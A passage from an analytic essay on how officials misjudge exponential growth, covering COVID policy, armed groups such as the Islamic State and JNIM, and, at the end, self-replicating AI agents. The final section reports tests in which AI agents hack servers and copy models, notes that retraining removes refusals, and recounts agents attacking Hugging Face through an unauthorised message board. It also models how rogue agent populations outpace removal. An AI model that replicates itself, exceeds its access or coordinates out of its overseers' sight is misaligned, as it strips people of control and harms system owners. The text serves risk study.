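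SAGE gave more weight to the risk of a second peak. On 13 March, its members agreed unanimously that completely suppressing the virus would cause one, and thought it nearly certain that China would have one when it relaxed its controls. If most people were going to catch the virus anyway, spreading the infections out made more sense than using up the public's patience to stop them in March. This argument doesn't depend on misjudging growth. China did have an enormous wave when it abandoned its controls in late 2022, but most of its population had been vaccinated by then. SAGE was right that the virus would come back, but it put little value on the time a country could gain by suppressing it.

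The plan also assumed that the government could time its measures precisely. *SAGE 13 minutes* (2020) records that on 5 March SAGE saw no scientific grounds for abandoning containment, although intensive care units had already found patients with no link to travel. SAGE proposed isolating patients and their households within one to two weeks and protecting vulnerable people about two weeks after that. This schedule might have worked if cases doubled every week, but if they doubled every three days, they would grow about 25-fold between the two steps unless the first one slowed them.

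The economic motive is easiest to find in politicians' statements. In a speech on 3 February, Johnson warned that panic over the new virus could do unnecessary economic damage. In a tweet on 24 February, Trump said the virus was under control and mentioned the stock market. SAGE's minutes contain much less about costs, because economics was not its job. On 23 March, it advised for the first time investigating how the economic effects of restrictions might damage people's health.

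Political influence is clearest in the American case, because Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he was playing the virus down. An administration that wants to reassure the public has less reason to look hard for cases. But the CDC's faulty test was a technical failure, and there is no good evidence that anyone sabotaged it to keep case counts low.

The British response in the autumn of 2020 helps separate these explanations. By then, ministers had been through one wave, testing was far better and scientists understood the virus. If missing data or unfamiliarity with exponential growth had been the main cause of delay in March, the government should have acted faster the second time. Hallett found that it was late again. She thinks a short lockdown in late September or early October might have made the November lockdown shorter and less severe, or even prevented it, but ministers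 did not order one. Wales received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions but waited until 23 October to impose a two-week lockdown. Scotland, by contrast, quickly imposed strict local measures, and its cases grew more slowly.

The autumn evidence isn't conclusive, because ministers had also heard at least one projection that proved too high. On 21 September, Vallance showed the public that if cases doubled every seven days, the UK would have about 49,000 new cases a day by mid-October. The actual number was roughly a third of that. He had presented it as an illustration, not a forecast, but it gave sceptics an obvious example of exponential reasoning going wrong. Still, cases kept rising, and England was in lockdown again by 5 November. The government had not acted early, despite better data and seven months' experience of exponential growth.

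## How officials read fast-growing armed groups

Infections grow exponentially as long as there are enough people to infect, but armed groups may not, because their fighters have to persuade or force others to join. Most groups that try this stay small. Officials should therefore be blamed for missing exponential growth only if there is evidence that the group was growing exponentially.

### How success can feed further growth

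A large armed group can use its money to recruit more people than a small one can. Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali and neighbouring countries, taxes the people it controls. Arab News' *Al Qaeda-linked militants curb their brutality in seized Malian territory* (2026) describes a village on the Niger River where JNIM fighters summon the men to a mosque every few months to collect tax on crops and cattle. If JNIM controlled twice as many villages, it could collect roughly twice as much tax.

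Taking territory can also help an armed group take more. Karr's *Is Mali the Next Afghanistan, Syria, or Somalia?* explains how JNIM blockades a town until its leaders accept a "survival pact". The town often promises to stop helping the army, and in many cases its militia hands over its weapons. Nearby soldiers lose information and supplies, and have abandoned some outposts. In Afghanistan in 2021, each surrender gave the Taliban more weapons, people and revenue, which helped bring about the next surrender.

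Armed groups can use weapons captured in one battle to fight the next. In 2025, JNIM used a looted anti-aircraft gun to hold off government aircraft and stay in a provincial capital in Burkina Faso for several days. The Islamic State captured far more equipment when it took the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014. Iraq's prime minister later said his forces had lost 2,300 Humvees there.

There is some statistical evidence for this kind of feedback. In *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009), Clauset and Gleditsch analysed attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2008 and found that groups attack more often as they gain size and experience. They argue that attacks help a group grow, which leads to more attacks. Individual attacks do not become deadlier, so large groups kill more people mainly because they attack more often.

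But many gains do not depend on a group's size. In late 2025, someone paid a ransom of about $50 million for a hostage in Mali. According to Africanews' *UN says $50 million ransom fueled Al-Qaeda offensive in Mali* (2026), most of it went to fighters in the region. Karr puts JNIM at 6,000 fighters, so the ransom came to about $8,300 per fighter. That could pay for a lot of recruitment, but even if JNIM doubled its fighters, it couldn't count on receiving twice as much the next year. Prison breaks and mergers with other groups also add many fighters at once.

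Growth can also provoke resistance. Local clans in Somalia rose up against al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate there, from 2021 to 2023 after the group taxed them heavily and conscripted their men.

Finally, a group can appear to be growing when it has only moved its fighters. UN sanctions monitors report in the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026) that, according to governments, JNIM's attacks in Burkina Faso slowed in September 2025 because it had sent fighters to Mali. An official in Mali who counted only local attacks would have overestimated the group's growth.

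### The shrinking gaps between attacks

A group's attacks are easier to count than its members. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) reported in *Science* that the time between a group's early fatal attacks is a good indicator of how often it will kill later. They studied insurgents in individual provinces of Afghanistan and Iraq, and terrorist groups worldwide.

In a preprint on the two wars, *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks* (2011), they counted "fatal days", on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in a province. If τ1 is the gap between the first two fatal days, the nth gap is roughly

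τn = τ1 · n^(−b)

This is a power law in which the exponent b measures how quickly the gaps between attacks shrink and shows whether the attacks are compounding. In this example, the first gap is 100 days.

| b | Length of the 25th gap | End of the 25th gap | End of the 100th gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 days | Day 2,500 | Day 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 20 days | Day 864 | Day 1,859 |
| 1 | 4 days | Day 382 | Day 519 |

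When b is 1, the total number of fatal days grows exponentially and soon doubles about every 69 days. When b is 0.5, the total grows with the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. The number of fatal days per month then rises by about the same amount every month, which is what someone with severe exponential growth bias would expect.

Johnson and colleagues found that values of b were scattered around 0.5 and exceeded 1 in only a few provinces. So attacks usually accelerated, but more slowly than they would have with a constant doubling time. An analyst who projected a short doubling time from the first few attacks for years would usually have forecast far too many attacks.

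They explain the pattern by comparing the war to a race in which the insurgents adapt and the army responds. If the insurgents' lead rises or falls by one step at random after each fatal day, its typical size after n steps is proportional to the square root of n, which gives a b of 0.5. If the army never responds effectively, the lead grows by one step every time, b is 1, and attacks in the model grow exponentially.

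They also found that provinces with longer first gaps tended to have a higher b:

b = 0.91 · log10(τ1) − 1.25

This formula gives a b of 0.30 for a first gap of 50 days and 0.84 for a first gap of 200 days. In both cases, the 13th gap is about 23 days. If the relationship is real, a long first gap doesn't mean a province will stay quiet. However, the researchers estimated b and τ1 by fitting a line to the same data, and an error that makes one too high tends to make the other too high. That could account for part of the relationship.

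Only about half of the provinces had enough fatal days for the analysis, so the results describe places where the insurgency had already taken hold. Coalition deaths also depend on how soldiers travel and how well their vehicles protect them. In Iraq, the gaps between fatal days began to lengthen around the time the United States sent more troops in 2007. A formula based on the early gaps could not have predicted this change.

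### Why it usually pays to bet against a small group

Most armed groups never become a serious threat. Lewis's *How Insurgency Begins* identifies 16 rebel groups that formed in Uganda after 1986. Only four became viable threats to the government, and the other 12 could not hold a base in the country for more than a month or two. Her research poster, *Initiating Insurgency*, sets a low bar for viability, requiring a group to keep a base in the country for at least three months with at least 100 troops.

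An official who dismissed all 16 groups would have been right three times out of four. One of the four he got wrong would have been the Lord's Resistance Army, which fought for two decades, abducted roughly 25,000 children and helped to drive an estimated 1.8 million people from their homes. Under the rule given earlier for acting on uncertain evidence, a one-in-four chance justifies an early response if waiting would do more than three times as much damage as a false alarm, as it would with a group like this one.

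It is hard to tell which group to worry about. Lewis reports that the Lord's Resistance Army looked much like the other 15 at first. It had few weapons and tried to win over villagers with songs and friendly conversation. She argues that a new group's survival depends mainly on whether local people keep its location secret, since even a weak government can destroy a small group it can find. Rumours favourable to the rebels spread more easily where most people belong to one ethnic group and are connected by kinship. An official could therefore learn more from the area where a group forms than from its first few attacks.

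Terrorist groups have a similar record. *How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki, 2008) found that 43% of the groups that ended did so by joining the political process, and 40% because police and intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members. These figures come from a RAND database of 648 groups active since 1968. Nearly two-thirds of them never reached 100 members, and only 30 (just under 5%) ever exceeded 10,000.

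Very large groups were also much harder to defeat. They achieved their goals more than a quarter of the time, while groups with fewer than 1,000 members rarely did. Larger groups may also have started with more support, so size itself may not explain the difference. Still, the pattern suggests that an official who waits for proof that a group can grow may face a much stronger opponent.

Even these numbers probably understate how many groups fail, because the smallest ones leave few records. Only seven of Lewis's 16 Ugandan groups appear in a widely used database of armed conflicts, which requires at least 25 battle deaths in a year. If all four viable groups are among those seven, a researcher who relied on the database would think that 57% of groups become viable, instead of 25%. Across central and eastern Africa, Lewis found 83 groups between 1997 and 2015, and only 32% of them appear in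 the database, according to a review published by PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that helps produce it.

Another database, Correlates of War, dates the start of the Lord's Resistance Army conflict to 1993, five years after the group formed. Someone who studies the war from that date will miss the period when it was easiest to prevent.

As with epidemics, exaggerated warnings about armed groups get less attention than missed threats. In 2002, American officials reportedly suspected that as many as 5,000 people in the United States had links to al-Qaeda, but the FBI concluded in an internal 2005 report that it had found no true sleeper cells.

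The insurgency in Iraq, the Islamic State and JNIM all became large, so these cases can show how officials went wrong but not how often they underestimate armed groups.

### Iraq, 2003 and 2004

After the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, its commanders planned to reduce their force to about 30,000 troops by September. In June, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld called the remaining opponents "pockets of dead-enders". He expected the resistance to shrink, which is a different error from expecting it to grow linearly.

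On 13 November, General John Abizaid, who commanded American forces in the region, said that no more than 5,000 people were actively fighting the coalition. He warned that they were dangerous despite their small number, because they were well organised and had plenty of money and ammunition. On the same day, *The Guardian* reported that one military intelligence assessment put the number of insurgents at 50,000.

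In July 2004, American officials told the Associated Press that the insurgency could call on as many as 20,000 people, including part-time fighters. The military analyst Anthony Cordesman said that the old figure of 5,000 had never been more than a guess. The doubling times in the table start from Abizaid's figure of 5,000.

| Date | Estimate | Who it included | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
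| November 2003 | Up to 5,000 | Active fighters | |
| July 2004 | Up to 20,000 | Full-time and part-time fighters | 4 months |
| October 2004 | 8,000 to 12,000 | Hard core | 9 to 16 months |
| October 2004 | More than 20,000 | Hard core and active supporters | Less than 6 months |
| January 2005 | 40,000 | Hard core, according to Iraq's intelligence chief | 5 months |
| January 2005 | 200,000 | Hard core and supporters, according to the same official | 3 months |

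These estimates are too inconsistent to show how fast the insurgency grew. Much of the apparent increase came from counting part-time fighters and supporters, many of whom may have been involved all along.

Attack counts suggest slower growth. The Brookings Institution's *Iraq Index*, a collection of official and other figures, put attacks at about 32 a day in November 2003 and 77 a day a year later, which gives a doubling time of nine to ten months.

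The American estimates did not keep doubling either. In July 2005 they were still no higher than about 20,000. If they had continued to double every four months after July 2004, they would have reached 160,000 by then. If they had grown by the same number of people each month as before, they would have reached about 42,500.

The military's reports of its own success should have raised doubts about the strength estimates. General George Casey, the American commander in Iraq, said in January 2005 that his forces had killed or captured 15,000 suspected insurgents in the past year. An armed group's net growth depends on recruitment as well as losses. If the insurgency grew from 5,000 to 20,000 over roughly the same period despite losing 15,000, it must have gained about 30,000 people. Many of the prisoners were probably not insurgents, but the figures still suggest either very fast recruitment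 or an initial estimate that was much too low.

Much of the insurgency's early growth also depended little on how large it already was. In May 2003, the American administrator in Baghdad dissolved the Iraqi army, leaving hundreds of thousands of trained men without jobs. In April 2004, fighting in Fallujah and an uprising by the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr's militia brought many new fighters into the war within days.

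Some analysts had seen the danger early. In January 2003, two months before the invasion, the US National Intelligence Council warned that remnants of Saddam Hussein's government might wage a guerrilla war. In November, the CIA's station chief in Baghdad reported that the insurgency was gaining ground. In September 2004, during his re-election campaign, President George W. Bush said the CIA was "just guessing" when a reporter asked him about a gloomy new intelligence estimate.

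The Americans also relied too heavily on new Iraqi forces. After the fighting in April 2004, Major General Martin Dempsey said about 40% of the Iraqi security forces in his area had walked off the job and another 10% had worked against the coalition. An official who had correctly predicted the number of insurgents could still have badly overestimated how many people would fight them.

### The Islamic State, 2010 to 2014

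By 2010, the Islamic State's predecessor in Iraq seemed close to defeat. In June, General Ray Odierno, the American commander there, said that American and Iraqi forces had killed or captured 34 of the group's 42 top leaders within three months.

When American troops left Iraq in December 2011, President Barack Obama said they were leaving behind a "sovereign, stable and self-reliant Iraq". A few weeks earlier, Major General Jeffrey Buchanan, the American military's spokesman there, had told *The New York Times* that al-Qaeda in Iraq had 800 to 1,000 members and could recover if Iraqi forces did not keep up the pressure.

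The group recovered quickly. In October 2012, the Associated Press reported official estimates that it had grown from about 1,000 fighters to 2,500 in a year. Its attacks had risen from 75 a week earlier that year to 140.

| Date | Estimated fighters | Area | Doubling time since the previous estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2011 | About 1,000 | Iraq | |
| October 2012 | 2,500 | Iraq | 9 months |
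| Mid-2014 | Up to 10,000 | Iraq and Syria | 10 months |
| September 2014 | 20,000 to 31,500 | Iraq and Syria | 3 months or less |

The last increase was partly a correction. The CIA said that its new estimate reflected more intelligence as well as faster recruitment after the group's victories in June. Unlike the early figures, the new estimate also included Syria, where the group expanded during the civil war, so the doubling time between the second and third estimates is probably too short for Iraq alone.

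Still, this growth looks more exponential than the growth in Iraq ten years earlier. In October 2012, someone who expected the group to keep adding 1,500 fighters a year would have forecast about 5,400 fighters for September 2014. Someone who expected it to keep growing 2.5-fold a year would have forecast about 14,500. Both forecasts would have been too low, but the exponential one would have been much closer.

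American officials knew the violence was increasing rapidly. In November 2013, Brett McGurk, a State Department official responsible for Iraq, told Congress that suicide attacks had risen from between 5 and 10 a month in 2011 and 2012 to about 30. If the rise took roughly a year, the number of attacks doubled every five to eight months.

In January 2014, shortly after the Islamic State entered Fallujah, *The New Yorker* published an interview in which Obama compared such groups to a junior sports team wearing professional uniforms. He was distinguishing groups that were planning attacks on the United States from groups fighting for local power, though critics often cite the remark as proof that he thought the Islamic State was too small to matter. He may have misjudged the group's ambitions but not its growth rate.

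In February 2014, Lieutenant General Michael Flynn, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the Senate that the Islamic State (ISIS) would probably try to take territory in Iraq and Syria that year. In June, it captured Mosul from a much larger government force.

Director of National Intelligence James Clapper later said that American agencies had underestimated the group, overestimated the Iraqi army and not foreseen the army's collapse in the north. He called the will to fight "an imponderable". In November 2014, Iraq's new prime minister announced that the army had been paying 50,000 soldiers who did not exist or did not turn up. The army was therefore weaker than it appeared on paper, and its sudden collapse gave the group money, weapons and recruits.

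Better projection could have helped in this case. An official who applied the growth of 2011 and 2012 to the next two years would have expected a force several times larger. But the official would also have needed to know how few soldiers would resist it.

### JNIM, up to late 2026

Several jihadist groups merged to form JNIM in 2017. At the end of the 2010s, the US State Department estimated that JNIM had between 1,000 and 2,000 fighters. Karr's figure of 6,000 dates from shortly before JNIM's offensive of April 2026. If both estimates are right, JNIM doubled every two to four years.

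Deaths from jihadist violence in the region give a clearer picture, though they also include killings by JNIM's rivals.

| Period | Deaths a year | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2019 | 770 to more than 4,000 | 15 months |
| 2019 to 2024 | 4,000 to 10,400 | 3.6 years |

The 2016 and 2019 figures come from a UN envoy's briefing and cover terrorist attacks in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger. The 2024 figure comes from the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, part of the US Department of Defense, and covers deaths linked to militant Islamist groups in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara. If deaths had kept doubling every 15 months, there would have been about 62,000 in 2024, and the definitions probably don't differ enough to hide an increase that large. If the annual toll had instead kept rising by about 1,080 a year, as it did from 2016 to 2019, it would have reached about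 9,400, which is close to the 2024 figure.

The threat to Mali's government nevertheless grew. Karr counts 14 JNIM attacks in Mali in 2025 that each killed at least 20 people, more than in all of 2024. In September 2025, JNIM began blocking fuel deliveries to Bamako, the capital, and some commentators predicted the city would soon fall. The city did not fall, and by early 2026 the situation had improved slightly.

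According to the UN monitors' report of February 2026, governments thought JNIM was unlikely to capture Bamako soon because it lacked the capacity to occupy the city. Karr agreed, partly because JNIM had only one fighter for every ten soldiers in Mali and Burkina Faso. The Syrian rebels who took power in 2024 and the Taliban, who took power in 2021, had one for every five or six. If the number of soldiers stayed the same, JNIM would have to almost double in size to match them, which would take roughly two to four years at its apparent growth rate.

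On 25 April 2026, JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front, a separatist group, attacked across Mali. A suicide bomber killed the defence minister at his home in an army town outside Bamako (Nasrullah, 2026, *Victory for al-Qaeda’s Affiliate in Mali Would be a Catastrophe*). The insurgents took all of Kidal and most of Gao in the north, and JNIM declared a "total siege" of the capital.

An exponential forecast of JNIM's numbers would not have predicted this, because the alliance with the separatists added experienced fighters all at once and the attack came as a surprise. The governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger had expected to need more troops. Ten days before the offensive, they raised the authorised strength of their joint force from 5,000 to 15,000, according to the United Nations (2026). But training and deploying soldiers takes much longer than authorising them.

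Nasrullah wrote in July that many observers considered Mali's fall inevitable. JNIM kept attacking but had not won by late November. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) reported an attack on a post at the edge of Bamako in September and a drone strike on a base in central Mali. PressAfrik's *Mali* (2026) reported attacks on at least two positions of the army and its Russian partners on 21 November. In early December, Garofalo (2026), in *JNIM*, still described the group as highly capable. The governments that doubted in February that JNIM would soon take Bamako may therefore have been right about the city while underestimating what the group could do elsewhere.

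Mali's figures are hard to reconcile with estimates of JNIM's size. Journal du Mali's *Situation sécuritaire* (2026) reports that the army said it had put more than 4,880 fighters out of action between May and 20 October. That is 81% of Karr's estimate of 6,000 JNIM fighters across all the countries where the group operates. The army's total includes other armed groups and may be exaggerated. If JNIM had suffered all these losses and kept its strength at 6,000, it would have had to recruit about 860 people a month, or 14% of its force.

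The government also has a history of hiding bad news. Africanews' *Malian Jihadist* (2026) reports that the government put the toll of the April attacks at one dead and 16 injured, but Nasrullah says the bombing at the defence minister's home alone killed at least four people. Karr describes how the military rulers cracked down on independent journalists to protect their claim that the army was growing stronger, because their popularity depended on it.

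Mali's rulers also replaced nearly 2,500 French soldiers and 12,000 UN peacekeepers with about 2,000 Russian mercenaries. They had real grievances, since violence had worsened while the foreign troops were there. But the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Attacks in Mali Mark Long Trajectory of Worsening Security* (2026) calls it a paradox that they rejected regional and international partners as the threat grew. Losing those partners left Mali less able to respond, whatever its rulers thought about JNIM's growth.

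### Bad projection, old estimates or other motives

In only one of the three cases would extending the early growth rate have worked better than extending a straight line.

| Forecast | Straight line | Constant growth rate | Later estimate | What officials expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi insurgents, July 2005 | 42,500 | 160,000 | Up to 20,000 | At first, a fading resistance |
| Islamic State fighters, September 2014 | 5,400 | 14,500 | 20,000 to 31,500 | A local threat that Iraqi forces could contain |
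| Deaths from jihadist violence in the Sahel, 2024 | 9,400 | 62,000 | 10,400 | In Mali, an army that was growing stronger |

None of the officials quoted here publicly forecast that an armed group would grow by equal steps. They mostly described a group's current size or predicted its defeat. Exponential growth bias could still have made them feel they had time, but their statements do not show this. The Islamic State is the most likely example of the bias, because officials had good evidence that it was growing quickly and still seem to have been surprised by its size in 2014.

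There is better evidence that officials relied on old estimates. Officials kept using the figure of 5,000 Iraqi insurgents for months in 2004, even as attacks increased and the coalition reported thousands of captures. An old estimate does more harm the faster a group grows, but the remedy is to count again rather than to learn about compounding.

There is stronger evidence that officials overestimated local forces. Dempsey and Clapper both acknowledged that Iraqi units had collapsed or refused to fight. They had misjudged their capacity to respond as well as the size of the threat. A modest overestimate of capacity reduces the time available to respond only slightly, but if most of an army disappears in a few days, as it did around Mosul, the reduction can equal several doubling times.

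Political motives are plausible in all three cases but hard to prove. Bush was seeking re-election, Obama had promised to end the war in Iraq, and Mali's rulers had justified their coups by promising security. There is more direct evidence of a political motive in a case from the Vietnam War. In August 1967, General Creighton Abrams objected to including part-time militia in the official count of enemy forces. He warned in a cable that the press would see a large increase and draw an "erroneous and gloomy conclusion". The agreed estimate left the militia out.

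Analysts at US Central Command later alleged that their superiors had made reports on the war against the Islamic State too optimistic. A group of House Republicans agreed in 2016 that the command's reports had been more positive than events justified. In 2017, the Pentagon's inspector general found serious management problems but did not substantiate the claim that senior officials had falsified intelligence. Both investigations concerned work done mostly after the fall of Mosul, so they can't explain why the city's fall came as a surprise.

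Psychologists have tested intelligence professionals for other errors. In 2014, Reyna and colleagues found that American intelligence agents were more easily swayed than college students by whether a choice was described in terms of gains or losses. The same year, Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them accurate and, if anything, too cautious. Neither study measured how people project compounding growth, and the evidence for exponential growth bias in intelligence analysts still comes mainly from experiments with students and the public.

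Researchers could test for this bias directly with a simple exercise: show analysts several dated estimates of an invented group's strength, tell them its growth rate will stay the same, and ask how large it will be in two years. They could then ask the same analysts to forecast the growth of real groups, including some that later collapsed, to see whether those who underestimate compounding in the exercise also underestimate the real groups that grow.

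## Models and tests of growth in self-replicating AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks on a computer. If an agent could take over or rent another machine and start a working copy of itself there, the copy could do the same. Ten such agents running small scams would be a nuisance. If their number doubled every three days, there would be about 100 after ten days, which might still look like a nuisance, and about a million after 50 days.

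As with epidemics and armed groups, the number of self-replicating agents grows only if additions outpace losses. Several research teams have measured how often agents manage to copy themselves onto weakly defended machines. There is much less evidence about how quickly defenders would remove the copies.

### What counts as one copy

Crawley and Tanaka count only active AI systems that can help add more, because an agent could copy its model's files to a thousand machines that lack the memory to run them. A controlling model and its assistants count as one system if they act as one. An agent that was already running also counts if it joins in, so a population can grow by recruitment as well as by copying.

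By this definition, the number of infected machines can be much higher than the number of copies. Researchers at Anthropic needed 15 cheap Android TV boxes to run one small model. If every copy needed that many, 1,500 infected boxes would run only 100 copies.

### From METR's warning to working copies

In November 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. It describes a scenario in which agents outside anyone's control earn money, buy computing power and use it to run more agents. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. It estimated that agents with 5% of the market in business email fraud would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

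Growth of this kind depends on profit. Suppose a copy pays $1.50 an hour, or $36 a day, to rent a suitable processor. If it earns $54 a day, it can pay its own rent and half the rent for another copy, so the population can grow by 50% a day. If it earns $30, it can't cover its own rent. Income per copy would probably fall as more agents tried the same frauds.

According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters of rogue agents. But it gave a specific test threshold for this threat lower priority than measuring general abilities, such as adapting to new problems. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have stopped using replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards.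 These decisions don't show that any of the three organizations underestimated compounding, since tests of general autonomy may give an earlier warning.

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that tests the separate skills an agent would need to replicate itself. They concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. They found that models were good at obtaining computing power and worse at installing themselves on it and keeping access. They also warned that an agent could pass every task and still fail to replicate from start to finish.

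The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% or better chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This standard is low, since a model that succeeds on only 7% of single tries would meet it.

Air and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They told an agent to break into a server, copy a model there and get the copy running. For the Claude models, the table gives the share of runs that reached each stage, excluding runs in which the model refused.

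| Stage reached | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the server | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Model files copied | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Copied model started | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Copied model answering | 6% | 16% | 81% |

Claude Opus 4 broke into the server every time but rarely installed a working model, so its success rate was only 6% because of the last few steps. Improvement in those steps was enough to raise the rate to 81% in nine months. An official who saw only the final scores in May 2025 might have thought that agents were bad at every part of the task. This mistake differs from misjudging exponential growth, but it could also delay the response.

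Claude's users can't download its files, so in these tests Claude copied Qwen, a model that anyone can download. Qwen did worse when it copied itself. The larger version succeeded in 19% of its first attacks, and copies made in earlier rounds succeeded in 9% of attacks on a second server and 6% on a third. Each round used different targets, so the decline does not show that the copies were getting worse. Qwen gained full control of the second server more often than the first, but it had more trouble transferring the files.

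These rates also exclude attempts that the models refused. The larger Qwen refused 327 of the 421 third-round attempts, and counting those as failures lowers its success rate from 6% to 1.4%. But Air and colleagues point out that retraining can remove refusals from a downloadable model, so the lower rate would not limit a criminal who did this.

A smaller Qwen model then copied itself across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, with no human help after the first instruction. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked only one new machine, so the total grew by one at each step, from one machine to four. If every copy had kept attacking and succeeded each time, the total would have reached eight after three steps.

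In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman tested cheaper hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), they found that a small model could get a language model running on eight of nine types of device. They think an AI population on household devices might double within days. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes a further test on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger downloadable model, spread to all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models managed individual steps but could not carry them out in sequence.

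However, the simulated devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so the model directed the copying from a separate server. The machines it reached could not have continued without that server. By Crawley and Tanaka's definition, those machines were arguably still part of one active copy.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest data on growth over time. It tested a worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine, that used a language model to plan its attacks. In each of 15 runs, the worm had a week to spread through a test network of 33 machines. It reached 20.4 of them on average, or 61.8%.

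The worm's growth was "initially linear" and then slowed, so a straight line would have fitted the early counts better than a constant doubling time. Guan and colleagues don't test why it grew this way. There were only 33 machines, so the worm may have used up the easy targets before compounding could show. Its agents also avoided attacking the same machine, so additional agents may have had little to do. The researchers supplied the computing power for all the agents' reasoning, so these runs can't show how fast a worm would grow if it had to find its own computing power. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%).

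Nobody seems to have confirmed a self-sustaining population outside such tests. A security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* in May 2026 knew of no case of malware spreading with its own language model. In October, Crawley and Tanaka wrote that their theory predicts rapid population growth of this kind, but that nobody had yet observed it. An unreported population could still exist.

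In the closest real case, a group of AI agents grew by recruiting agents that OpenAI was already running. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

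### Twelve hours of copying

Suppose that every copy makes one attempt every 50 minutes, close to the pace of the four-machine chain. Each success adds one copy, nobody removes any, and there are always more targets. If p is the success rate, t the time that has passed and τ the length of an attempt, one agent becomes on average

(1 + p)^(t/τ)

Twelve hours is enough time for 14.4 attempts. The last column shows how long copies would need to survive on average for the population to grow if defenders did remove them.

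| Success per attempt | Measured for | Copies after 12 hours | Doubling time | Survival needed for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Claude Opus 4, and Qwen at the third server | 2 | 10 hours | 14 hours |
| 33% | GPT-5.4, and the smaller Qwen | 61 | 2 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 81% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5,100 | 1 hour | 1 hour |

Even at 81%, there would be only about eight copies after three hours. An observer who expected the same increase in every later three-hour period would forecast 31 copies by the end instead of 5,100.

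Palisade Research built a public simulator on similar assumptions. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours in the simulation. The formula gives almost the same number if an attempt takes 45 minutes instead of 50. Air and colleagues report times of 30 to 60 minutes. At 81% success, 30-minute attempts would give 1.5 million copies in 12 hours, and 60-minute attempts would give 1,200.

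The success rate is uncertain too, because it comes from only 36 runs. Its 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 90%, which corresponds to between 1,400 and 10,000 copies at one attempt every 50 minutes.

The simulator also assumes that the copies are as capable as the original, but in the experiment Claude was installing Qwen. If one Claude agent kept installing Qwen copies at 81% success, and those copies then reproduced at Qwen's own rate, there would be about 20 copies after 14 rounds with Qwen's success rate at 9%, and about 45 with it at 19%. Reaching thousands of copies would require Claude itself to direct the attacks from many machines at once, which Anthropic could stop by cutting off access.

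Palisade Research calls its figure of 13,000 a ceiling, which the assumption of unlimited targets alone justifies. The simulation shows how fast the agents' numbers could compound if everything went right for them, but it isn't a forecast.

### When losses outpace additions

Crawley and Tanaka's model adds the losses. During each attempt of average length τ, a share μ of the active agents drops out because someone shuts them down or their money or access runs out. A successful attempt adds κ agents on average. If agents work alone and each attempt succeeds with probability q, the population grows when

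q > μ/κ

The right-hand side is the fraction of agents lost during each attempt, divided by the number of agents a success adds. If 10% of the agents disappear during each attempt, the population grows only if more than 10% of attempts succeed when a success adds one agent, or more than 5% when it adds two. As in the general birth-death theory, whether the population grows or shrinks does not depend on its size.

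So a low success rate isn't reassuring if the copies last a long time. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to notice an intrusion. A copy that survived for ten days could make 288 attempts at one every 50 minutes, so a success rate of 0.35% would be enough for growth. Three of the models in Palisade's tests never succeeded, but the lowest rate among the others was about 17 times that threshold.

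Real servers could easily be more than 17 times harder to capture, and an agent would also need time to find them. Owners might quickly notice someone else using their most expensive processors. But tests that measure only q can't show whether a population would grow, because growth depends just as much on how long copies survive.

Crawley and Tanaka then suppose that agents cooperate by sharing discoveries and dividing up the work. The whole population makes one joint attempt at a time, and a larger group is more likely to succeed:

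p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) · (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here N is the number of agents, and p_ref is the success rate that researchers measured in a group of N_ref agents. The parameter β measures how much cooperation helps. Each doubling of the group multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the population threshold:

N_crit = N_ref · [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

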